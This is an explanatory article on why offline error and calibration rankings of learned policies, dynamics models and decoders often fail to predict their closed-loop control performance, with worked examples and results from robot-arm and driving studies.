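# Why offline accuracy and calibration rankings can fail to predict online control performance

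## What do offline scores measure, and what does control performance measure?

In engineering, control means steering a system through feedback. A controller reads the state of a machine, issues a command, and reads the state again once the command has taken effect. Learned models now control robot arms, vehicles and prosthetic limbs. Developers usually compare these models offline first, by scoring them on recorded data without letting them act, because live tests take time and can break things. But developers ultimately care about online (or closed-loop) performance, which is how well the task gets done when the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The model with the best offline score often does not perform best online.

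In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to make a robot arm pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. A policy is a model that maps observations, here camera images and joint positions, to actions. Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, learned from the same 200 demonstrations. On recordings that neither had seen, SmolVLA's actions differed from the demonstrator's by 4.98 on average (in the arm's own joint units) and π0.5's by 5.11. On the real arm, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its attempts and π0.5 in 73%. The 0.13 difference in error is too small to put much weight on, but the two errors give no reason to expect a 35-percentage-point gap in success.

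### Scoring a recording and running the loop

The offline procedure went as follows. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control and kept 25 of them out of training. To score a policy, a program takes one frame from these 25, with its images and joint positions, and the policy outputs a sequence of actions for the coming steps. The program compares the sequence with what the demonstrator did over the same steps and stores the differences. It then goes on to another frame of the recording, whatever the policy has just output. The action error is the average over N frames, the H steps that the robot would execute before planning again, and J joints:

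action error = (1 / NHJ) · Σ |predicted action − demonstrated action|

For SmolVLA and π0.5, H was 50, and the arm has six joints.

For each online run, called a rollout, the experimenter puts the arm in its rest pose and the balls in one of ten standard layouts. The policy reads the camera images and outputs actions, the arm carries them out, and the policy then reads new images showing the result. This repeats until the ball is in the basket or 30 seconds have passed.

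In offline scoring, a wrong action therefore adds one entry to an average, and the next frame still comes from the demonstrator. During online control, the arm continues from wherever the wrong action put it, which may lead to further mistakes (compounding error).

Most of the gap between Cowling's two policies arose because SmolVLA often left the arm in its rest pose for the whole rollout. No demonstration contains this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The most similar recorded frames come just before the demonstrator's first movement, when holding still is correct. A policy that holds still scores well on those frames, and the recording then continues to the demonstrator's movement whatever the policy predicted. On the real arm, holding still leaves the camera images nearly unchanged, so the policy is likely to hold still again. Among the rollouts in which the arm did start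 moving, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%, about as close together as their offline errors.

### Measures on recorded data

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It suits models that choose among a few options, such as brake, accelerate, left and right. For a continuous output such as a steering angle, the usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of (predicted − recorded)². Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. A model that is off by 2 degrees on each of ten frames has a mean absolute error of 2 and a mean squared error of 4. A model that is perfect on nine frames and off by 20 degrees on the tenth has the same mean absolute error but a mean squared error of 40. Both averages stay the same whether the bad frame falls on an empty straight or in the middle of a turn. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López et al., 2018)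 found that two models with similar error can drive very differently.

Some models output probabilities, and for these the standard score is the log loss:

log loss = −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened in case i. An event that the model had put at 0.4 adds 0.92 to the sum, and one that it had put at 0.01 adds 4.61; the penalty has no upper limit. The Brier score is a gentler relative, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and no single case can add more than 1. Log loss reaches its minimum, on average, only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It thus mixes two things: how well the model tells cases apart, and whether its probabilities are numerically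 right.

Calibration concerns the numbers alone. A model is well calibrated if, of all the events to which it gives 80%, about 80% happen. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the n predictions into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, conf(Bₘ) their average predicted probability, and acc(Bₘ) the frequency with which the predicted event occurred. Suppose that a model forecasts, for 100 recorded grasps, whether the grasp will hold:

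| Predicted probability | Predictions | Average prediction | Grasps that held | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.20 | 5 (0.25) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 (0.40) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 (0.70) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.14, and most of it comes from overconfidence in the top bin. A forecast can have a low ECE without being useful. In this example 52 of the 100 grasps held, so a model that output 0.52 every time would have an ECE of zero, but its forecasts would not distinguish good grasps from bad ones.

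It also matters which outcome the probabilities refer to. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) computes the ECE of robot policies using success at the whole task as the outcome. The policy's confidence is the average probability it assigns to its own chosen action before the first movement. The formula is the same as for an ECE computed from single predictions on a recording, but this version is not an offline metric, because somebody has to run the policy to learn the outcomes.

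### Measures of control

The simplest online measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts that meet the task's criterion. Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test of 220 short routes, counts a route as a success only if the car finishes it without any infraction. Its other measure, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction and averages the results over all routes. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle (factor 0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 on it.

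*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on this test, including a starker reversal than the one on Cowling's arm. Among seven driving systems, UniAD had the smallest average distance from the recorded trajectory (0.73) but succeeded on 9.54% of routes, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and succeeded on 48.20%. Online scores also depend on the evaluation protocol. Hydra-NeXt's driving score is 65.89 under a protocol whose score penalises slow driving, and 73.86 under one that reports speed separately and allows more time.

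In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the online measure is the return. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition:

Gₜ = Σₖ γᵏ · Rₜ₊ₖ₊₁, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

R is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts about a third as much if it comes ten steps later. Researchers compare policies on expected return, which they estimate by averaging returns over many rollouts.

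Estimates of control performance are noisy. In Cowling's study, a success rate from ten rollouts has an uncertainty of about ±15 percentage points, while the offline error, averaged over as many as 13,372 frames, is precise to within a few percent. This precision is part of the appeal of offline scores, but it doesn't show that they are relevant to control performance.

### Policies, dynamics models and decoders

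A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers call it a world model when it learns from rich observations such as video. A planner, a separate search procedure, uses the model to predict the results of many candidate actions, then executes the one with the best predicted result. The model's offline score measures the distance between predicted and recorded next states. During control, however, its predictions affect the machine only through the planner's choice, and the planner may well consider actions that nobody took in the recording.

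A decoder translates signals from a person's brain or muscles into an intended movement, such as moving a cursor or prosthetic hand. Its offline score compares the decoded movement with the one the person was making, or trying to make, during a recorded session. When the decoder is in use, the person sees its errors and corrects for them, which changes the signals. Offline scoring generally has difficulty with people who respond to the system in this way. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for robots that act without waiting for instructions, attributes this to two assumptions behind replaying recorded human behaviour: that the robot never leaves the states in the data, and that the person's goals stay fixed. Both assumptions fail once the person and robot adapt to each other.

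"Accuracy" thus means how closely a policy matches a demonstrator's action, a dynamics model predicts the next state, or a decoder recovers a person's intention. These three measures need not relate to control performance in the same way.

### Self-induced and external shift

The states in a recording can differ from the states in use for two reasons. Self-induced shift is a change in the states a model encounters that its own actions cause. For example, the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a coffee boiler whose controller observes different temperatures depending on whether it was heating before. External shift is a change in conditions between recording and use that the model did not cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) calls these endogenous and exogenous shifts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger,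 Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs.

External and self-induced shift can both occur in one experiment. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux but ran the main tests in dimmer room light, between 117 and 394 lux. This external shift affected the results: one version of another policy, Diffusion Policy, moved the arm in 2 of 50 rollouts in the dim light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. Self-induced shift can occur without such a change, when a policy's own actions lead it into situations that its data barely cover. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a problem of data coverage, not as a change in the environment.

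New recordings under the new lighting will correct for much of an external shift, and they are equally useful for every candidate model. Self-induced shift differs from model to model because each model leads to different states, so no single fixed recording can represent the conditions that all the candidates will face.

One could imagine repairing the offline score by computing the same loss on the right states. Fybish and Susnjak describe a quantity of this kind, the performative risk:

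PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

The expected loss ℓ of a model with parameters θ on D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, is still not a measure of control performance, because it averages errors instead of counting finished tasks. If a car passes an obstacle on the left where the recorded driver passed on the right, its error is large even though it may have driven well. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists such penalties on valid alternatives as a cause of disagreement between offline scores and control performance, separate from the difference between the recorded states and those the model reaches when deployed.

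### Comparing two rankings

To choose a model, one does not need an offline score that predicts the success rate exactly. It is enough that the score puts the candidates in the right order, or at least puts a good one on top, as Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Take five invented policies:

| Model | Offline error | Success rate | Offline rank | Online rank |
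|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.12 | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 55% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.19 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.25 | 45% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models, here five, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only A and B differ, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Studies that correlate error with success report the same agreement as −0.90, because low error should go with high success, which makes −1 the perfect score. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, here nine out of ten.

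The offline ranking looks excellent by either measure, but a developer who trusts it deploys A, with a success rate of 60%, when B would have reached 90%. This 30-point loss is the selection regret, the best candidate's performance minus that of the candidate ranked first offline. If the swap had been between D and E instead, rho and pairwise agreement would be the same, but the regret would be zero. Neither measure accounts for the difference in performance between the swapped candidates or gives extra weight to the top of the list.

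Published results show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues report a rho of 0.90 across eight driving systems between the driving score and an offline score that combines safety and progress. DriveSuprim has the best offline score but a driving score of 83.02, while SparseDriveV2 has the best driving score, 89.15. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two offline errors on five robot policies that differ in the size of one component. Both errors have a rho of −0.70 with success, but selecting by one gives the best policy and selecting by the other gives a policy 2.92 points below it.

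For this reason *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies treatment policies in healthcare, reports both rank correlation and regret. It also reports regret@k, the performance gap between the best model overall and the best of the k models with the best offline scores. In the invented example regret@2 is zero because B, the best model overall, is in the offline top two. Live tests of A and B alone would probably identify B as the best, given enough rollouts. C and D are only five points apart, and ten rollouts of each could easily put them in the wrong order, so part of the disagreement between an offline and an online ranking may be noise in the online one.

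## Why can a small error on recorded data become a large one in use?

Even if live tests were free of noise, the policy with the smaller offline error could still be the worse controller. A machine whose state is a single number is enough to show this. Let x be its deviation from where it should be and u the action. At each step the deviation becomes

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without any action, the deviation grows by 20% at each step. The expert applies u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at each step instead. Small random disturbances push the machine off zero throughout the recording, but the expert's corrections hold the recorded deviations to a root mean square (the square root of the average square) of 0.1.

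Policy A always outputs 0. On the recording it is wrong by 0.7x, a root-mean-square error of 0.07. Policy B outputs −0.7x + 0.1, so it is wrong by 0.10 on every frame. A therefore ranks first offline. The table shows the deviation when the expert and each policy control the machine from a start of 0.1, with no further disturbances:

| Step | Expert | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
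| 1 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.249 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.619 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 3.834 | 0.200 |

Under A the deviation grows 38-fold in 20 steps, while under B it settles at 0.2. For the first three steps the deviation stays closer to zero under A, so a very short live test would match the offline ranking.

The offline score did not measure how each policy's error depends on the state. A's error is proportional to the deviation, so it is small on the recording only because the expert kept the deviation small. By step 20 the expert would output −2.68, but A still outputs 0. B's error is the same in every state, so B responds to a change in x exactly as the expert does. If a policy's output changes by k when x changes by 1, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.2 + k. Deviations die out only if that factor is between −1 and 1. The factor is 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B.

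The offline ranking also depends on how widely the recorded states spread. If the recorded deviations were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A's error would be 0.14 and B's would still be 0.10, so B would correctly rank first. The order flips at a deviation of 0.143. A skilled demonstrator, who rarely lets the machine stray, can therefore produce recordings that are worse for comparing policies.

### How mistakes add up over a run

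Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much such errors can raise total cost in behaviour cloning, which means training a policy by supervised learning to repeat the actions in demonstrations. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

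As long as the policy agrees with the expert, both pass through the same states, so the error rate from the recording applies. The chance that the first disagreement falls on any given step is at most ε, so the chance of a disagreement within T steps is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the policy may be in states that the recording doesn't cover. The proof therefore assumes the maximum cost of 1 for every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying this cost by the probability Tε gives the bound T²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the bound is tight because Ross and Bagnell found a system with three states in which the cost grows at this rate.

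With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound T²ε is 100, the highest total loss possible, so it rules nothing out. The real loss depends on what happens after a mistake. If mistakes are independent, the policy loses on average about 37 of the 100 steps when the machine never recovers from the first mistake, and about 1 when it recovers from each mistake after a single step.

A policy that errs in 0.5% of states (ε = 0.005) but never recovers loses about 22 steps, far more than the policy that errs in 1% of states and recovers at once. The offline error rate still ranks the first policy higher, because it does not measure whether a policy can recover from an error.

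In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner's current policy controls the machine, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains, and repeats. The error rate is now measured on states the learner itself reaches, so the proof no longer needs a worst-case assumption about what follows the first mistake. The excess cost is roughly μTε, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With μ = 1 and the same numbers as before, the excess cost is about 1 instead of 100.

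The bound is linear only if μ stays small. Foster and colleagues point out that μ can be as large as T, for instance when a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, which makes the bound quadratic again.

In the example of the two policies, the expert can recover from any deviation, and expert labels on the states each policy reaches would correct the ranking. Over the 20 steps starting from 0.1, A's root-mean-square error on those states is 0.90, and B's is 0.10. But this error is not an offline metric, because someone has to run each policy and an expert has to label states that the expert would not have entered. In many applications that is expensive or impossible, which is why researchers have returned to the question of how bad learning from recordings alone has to be.

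### Does a longer task make things worse?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how good a policy one can learn from n demonstrations, and find that the length of the task need not matter. They train with log loss, summed over all the steps of a demonstration. This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all the expert's actions in that demonstration, so training fits whole runs and not just separate frames.

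The analysis likewise counts a run as wrong if the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in it. This removes the problem of moving from the expert's states to the policy's own. The two runs coincide until the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the result is:

expert's reward − policy's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

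Both rewards are expected totals over a run. R is the largest total possible, |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the policy falls short of the expert by at most 0.14, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 500.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The expert's own policy must be among the candidates. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the task. The total reward must stay within R however long the task is. If the policy can earn up to 1 at each step, R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If each step also has its own parameters, the shortfall again grows quadratically. If no candidate matches the expert, a policy trained to minimise its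 plain error rate can again lose up to RTε, where ε is the best candidate's error rate.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps. As runs got longer, the gap between the learned policy's performance and the expert's stayed about the same for a simulated two-legged walker and shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. The gap grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex policy.

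In one run on the walker with log loss, validation loss (the loss on held-out demonstrations) closely tracked the reward during training. With squared error, some saved versions of the policy had nearly the same validation loss but clearly different rewards. These results come from a single environment, but they suggest that the choice of loss affects how far one can trust an offline score.

These proofs count any difference between the policy's action and the expert's as a disagreement, which works poorly for continuous actions. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees and the policy steers 3.01, they disagree. A policy that is always slightly off therefore has an error rate of 1, however small the differences are, and neither bound is useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such small differences can matter.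 In the control problems they construct, a learner can make its error on the expert's states small, but its error in use grows exponentially with the length of the task.

A simplified version of their argument applies to the plant above. Suppose the plant could be either x′ = 1.2x + u or x′ = −1.2x + u, and the recordings can't distinguish the two because the expert always brings x to zero at once, so the data contain almost no other values. A policy whose output changes by k per unit of x multiplies deviations by 1.2 + k in the first plant and by −1.2 + k in the second. For deviations to shrink, k must be between −2.2 and −0.2 in the first plant and between 0.2 and 2.2 in the second. No value of k satisfies both, so in at least one plant any small initial error grows at every step.

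The full proof uses plants with several dimensions that are stable when left alone, so a policy that does nothing would be safe. That policy would score poorly offline, though, because it would not match the expert's recorded actions. A smooth policy that does match them makes at least one of the possible plants unstable. The resulting error grows by at least 5% a step, a factor of about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the policy it returns is "simple", meaning that it responds smoothly to the current state alone and that any randomness in its actions does not depend on the state.

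Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the plant itself is unstable, there are problems in which no method can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it returns. The number of dimensions these problems need increases slowly with the length of the task.

They also trained policies on the stable construction. As training went on, validation loss fell but performance in use got worse, so picking the version with the best offline score would have given one of the worst controllers. Over long runs, random actions did better than the learned policies. Two techniques common in robotics helped: diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and action chunking, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before it reads the state again. Neither is "simple" in the theorem's sense. In the one-dimensional example, too, a policy that alternates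 between −1.2x and 1.2x brings either plant to zero within two steps.

Simple policies can also avoid exponential growth. If the learned policy stabilises the plant, the excess cost is at most a constant times the offline error summed over the run. With the deviation (capped at 1) as the cost, the formula gives a constant of 5.4 for policy B. Policy A has no such constant because its loop is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning is safe if the expert stabilises the plant and the recorded states spread widely enough around the expert's path. Such data show how the expert responds to deviations, as the recordings with a spread of 0.2 did for A and B.

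*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained a video-game agent on 300 recordings of players who all ran straight to one of three launch pads. The agent's loss converged, but it failed to reach a pad in about 20% of runs. When it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind. Its training data didn't include that view, and the most common action in the data was moving forward. Another agent, first trained on 9,875 hours of general play, failed in about 10% of runs and sometimes turned around after hitting the wall. Jelley, Cao and colleagues call the evidence about the wall anecdotal, and the two agents differed in more than how well their training data covered mistakes.

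The 2024 and 2025 results disagree because a learner can match the expert exactly in one setting but not in the other. Enough demonstrations can identify the expert's policy from a finite list of candidates, and the chance that the learner ever deviates from it then goes to zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the expert to be any of a broad class of smooth functions, which a finite set of demonstrations can narrow down but never to just one. They also assume that the learner doesn't know the plant and that the recordings miss the direction in which errors grow.

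The assumptions of Foster and colleagues seem plausible for a car that chooses between braking and accelerating, while the 2025 setting is closer to controlling joint angles and steering. But the exponential growth in the 2025 setting is a worst case in constructed problems, and the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, showed no growth with run length. A developer can't use either theory to tell which of two trained policies has the harmful kind of error.

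### Adding a network to a stabilising controller

Engineers often limit the risk by keeping a conventional controller in the loop and letting a neural network only add to its output. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) analyses how far such a network moves the machine from its intended states.

He tracks the sensitivity S, which is how much the state changes when the network's parameters θ change slightly. It follows the rule

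S′ = ΦS + Λ

Here Φ describes how the complete loop (machine, controller and network) passes on a small deviation from one step to the next, and Λ is the direct effect of the parameters on the next state. If the loop is stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of Φ are smaller than 1 in size, S settles down. A parameter error θ̃ then shifts the state by approximately

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λθ̃

For policy B, Φ is 0.5 and the constant error adds 0.1 per step, so the shift is 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, as in the table. For policy A, Φ is 1.2 and the formula does not apply. The shift is therefore bounded but not zero when the inner controller keeps the loop stable and the parameter error affects the machine. Near the machine's best operating point, the performance loss grows with the square of the shift, so a small shift does little harm.

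The analysis is local: it holds only near the states at which one has calculated Φ. Lippi's own experiment shows how much this matters. He simulated a Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a joint or spring that becomes stiffer as it moves further, with the equation

x′ = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which reacts to the current error and its rate of change, made the oscillator follow a wave of height 0.3. At that height the cubic term adds at most 0.004, so it barely affects the 150 recorded samples. A small network learned from these samples what the controller had left uncorrected, with a mean squared error of 0.0001. Lippi then froze the network, kept the PD controller running, and had the system follow a much larger wave. The system diverged in 64 of 100 simulated runs.

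The inner controller did not prevent this because its stabilising effect depends on the state. Near zero, the oscillator multiplies a deviation by 1.05, and the proportional part of the controller subtracts 0.6, which leaves 0.45. At x = 1.5 the cubic term raises the oscillator's own factor to about 2.06. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 1.46, so deviations grow. (This leaves out the derivative part and the network.)

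The reported averages cover only the 36 runs that stayed stable. In those, the mean squared tracking error was 0.204 with the PD controller alone and 0.122 with the frozen network added, so the network appears to help if one ignores the 64 failures. A version that kept learning during use, with a limit on the size of each update, reached 0.004.

Lippi attributes the divergence to self-induced shift, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause because he also changed the task from a small wave to a large one. This external shift would have taken the oscillator into unfamiliar states with any controller that followed the wave. The network's errors may have driven it further into those states. A fair test would keep the wave the same and change only whether the network acts.

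He calls the resulting drop in performance "Action Error" and measures it as the difference between the network's loss in training and its loss in use. The action error of Cowling's robot policies is a different quantity.

### Shortcuts that work only on recordings

The policies so far differ in how well they approximate the expert's response to the state. A policy can also predict the expert's actions from something else, most simply the previous action. One such policy for the original plant, C, ignores x and always outputs half of the previous action. Because the expert halves the deviation at each step, its next action is half the last one, apart from the correction for new disturbances. C's root-mean-square error on the recording is therefore only 0.061, lower than A's 0.07 and B's 0.10.

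In offline scoring, the previous action carries information about the state because the expert chose it by looking at x. In use, the previous action is C's own. C has the best offline score of the three policies, but if it starts from an action of 0, it outputs 0 forever, exactly like policy A, and doesn't control the machine at all. Even if its first action is right, C never corrects a later disturbance, which then grows by 20% a step.

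Researchers call this copycat behaviour. Copying the previous action predicts the recorded data well because recorded actions usually change slowly. In this plant, copying would not improve the predictions of a learner that could read x exactly, since −0.7x already predicts the expert perfectly. But it is hard for a robot to infer its state from camera images and easy for it to read its previous action from the input. Giving a policy more history can therefore lower its offline error and make it worse at control.

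Copying is one form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict most recorded braking correctly. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may not brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard removes information, but the policy must then rely on the view of the road.

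More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the light accompanies braking in those too. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where they imply different actions, such as a pedestrian in the road while the light is off and the car should already be braking. Such frames are rare when an expert brakes in time, but they appear as soon as a policy fails to brake. This is another reason labels on the learner's own states are useful. Foster and colleagues list causal confusion among the instabilities that current theory cannot explain because its assumptions are too coarse.

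The inertia problem is a version of this in which the misleading cue is the machine's own speed. Suppose a car is recorded at ten frames a second while it waits at a red light for 30 seconds, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last of the 300 frames. A policy that always stays still when the car is at rest is right in 299 frames, or 99.7%. Another policy starts correctly on green but also touches the accelerator in three frames during the wait, so it is right in 297 frames, or 99.0%. The first policy looks better offline, but in use it never leaves the light, because staying still keeps the speed at zero. Cowling's robot arm failed in a similar way, often never leaving its rest pose.

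## How often do offline and online rankings disagree for policies that imitate demonstrations?

These mechanisms can make an offline ranking fail. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to train many policies, score each one on recordings, and then let each one act. Codevilla and colleagues did this in 2018 with 45 driving models in CARLA, a simulator of towns with traffic.

### Steering models in a simulator

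Each model received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "left", and output a steering angle. The models imitated an automated expert with full knowledge of the map, which also controlled the throttle and brake in the tests. The models differed in the amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours), the cameras it came from, the number of network layers, the loss and the regularisation. The online test was 25 trips to set destinations. Codevilla and colleagues tested the models at several points in training. Their main results come from a town and weather absent from the training data.

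They compared the success rate with six offline metrics:

| Offline metric | What it measures on the recording | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average squared difference in steering angle | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Average difference in steering angle | 0.61 |
| Speed-weighted error | The same, multiplied by the car's speed | No improvement |
| Cumulative error | Speed-weighted errors summed over several steps, so that errors to the left and right cancel | No improvement |
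| Quantised error | Share of frames where model and expert differ on left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Share of frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |

These are absolute values of ordinary correlation coefficients, so 1 would be a perfect correlation. They cover only the half of the models with the better offline scores. A correlation of 0.39 means that squared error accounts for about 15% of the variation in success rate, and the best metric accounts for only 42%.

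Codevilla and colleagues had good reason to expect the cumulative error to predict driving performance better than it did, because random steering errors roughly cancel out, while a steady bias to one side takes the car off the road. It may have failed to help because it sums errors made on the expert's path, which contain no information about whether the model would steer back once the car had begun to drift.

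Changing the validation data helped more than changing the metric. With recordings from the forward camera alone, squared error had a correlation of 0.39 with success. The correlation rose to 0.54 on recordings in which random disturbances pushed the expert's steering off course, and to 0.77 on recordings that included two side cameras, angled 30 degrees left and right. An image from a side camera resembles the view from a car that has turned away from its lane, and a disturbed recording shows the expert recovering. Both kinds of data test how a model responds to deviations, and policies A and B in the one-dimensional example differed in that response.

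Developers mostly want to know which version to keep, so Codevilla and colleagues varied one setting at a time, such as the loss function, and checked in two towns whether the version with the lowest error was also the best driver. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, and the version with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best in 10. The reported success rates imply an average selection regret of 7.3 percentage points for squared error and 2.0 for thresholded relative error. Each test had 25 trips, so a single trip changes the success rate by 4 percentage points, and some of the wrong choices may be noise.

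Of the two models that Codevilla and colleagues found to drive very differently despite similar errors, one completed most of its trips. The other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Averages over real recordings can also hide poor accuracy in turns. On dashboard videos, three models that chose between accelerating, braking, left and right were 78.0% to 83.3% accurate overall, but 32.4% to 50.7% accurate in turns.

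### Does a small offline error mean that a model is safe?

A developer may also want to know whether a particular model will drive safely on a particular road. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, using three publicly available steering networks (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) in 90 simulated scenarios.

For the offline test, the simulator produced images along each road, each with the correct steering angle, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. For the online test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two limits correspond because, at 30 km/h, a constant error of 2.5 degrees moves a car about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

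The offline and online pass/fail results differed in 41 of the 90 scenarios for Autumn, 57 for Chauffeur and 54 for Komanda. In 150 of these 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every frame, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

Offline failure reliably predicted online failure, since 74 of the 76 cases that failed offline also failed online. Passing offline was weak evidence of passing online, because 77% of the 194 cases that passed offline failed online, only slightly below the 83% failure rate over all cases. Ul Haq and colleagues also searched for road and weather conditions under which offline testing would be enough, but no rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

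Such disagreements do not necessarily change the ranking of models. Chauffeur passed the most scenarios both offline (75) and online (18), while Komanda and Autumn passed 66 and 53 offline and 14 each online. An offline test that is too lenient for every model can still rank them correctly. However, on the real driving videos for which developers had built the networks, Chauffeur had the largest average error, at 1.4 degrees against 1.0 for Komanda and 0.9 for Autumn. The online differences are too small to show which offline ranking is right.

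### Scores for planned paths

Many newer driving models output a planned path instead of a steering angle, and developers now compare them mainly on a benchmark called NAVSIM. It takes one moment from a recorded drive, has the model plan the next four seconds, and simulates a car following that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score in its first version is:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

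NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, EP how far it progresses along the route, and C how comfortable the ride is. The score multiplies the other terms by NC and DAC, so an at-fault collision can reduce it to zero.

Wang and colleagues found a rho of 0.90 between this offline score and the driving score on Bench2Drive. Distance from the recorded path predicts the driving score much less well. For the seven systems with published values, they report a rho of −0.36 between distance and driving score, but the values they list give −0.14. Both are far from −1, which would mean perfect agreement.

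The rho of 0.90 probably overstates how well NAVSIM ranks good systems. The eight systems include weak ones such as UniAD, which are easy to rank at the bottom. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, rho is only 0.60. The results also come from different publications and mostly from single runs, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points of driving score.

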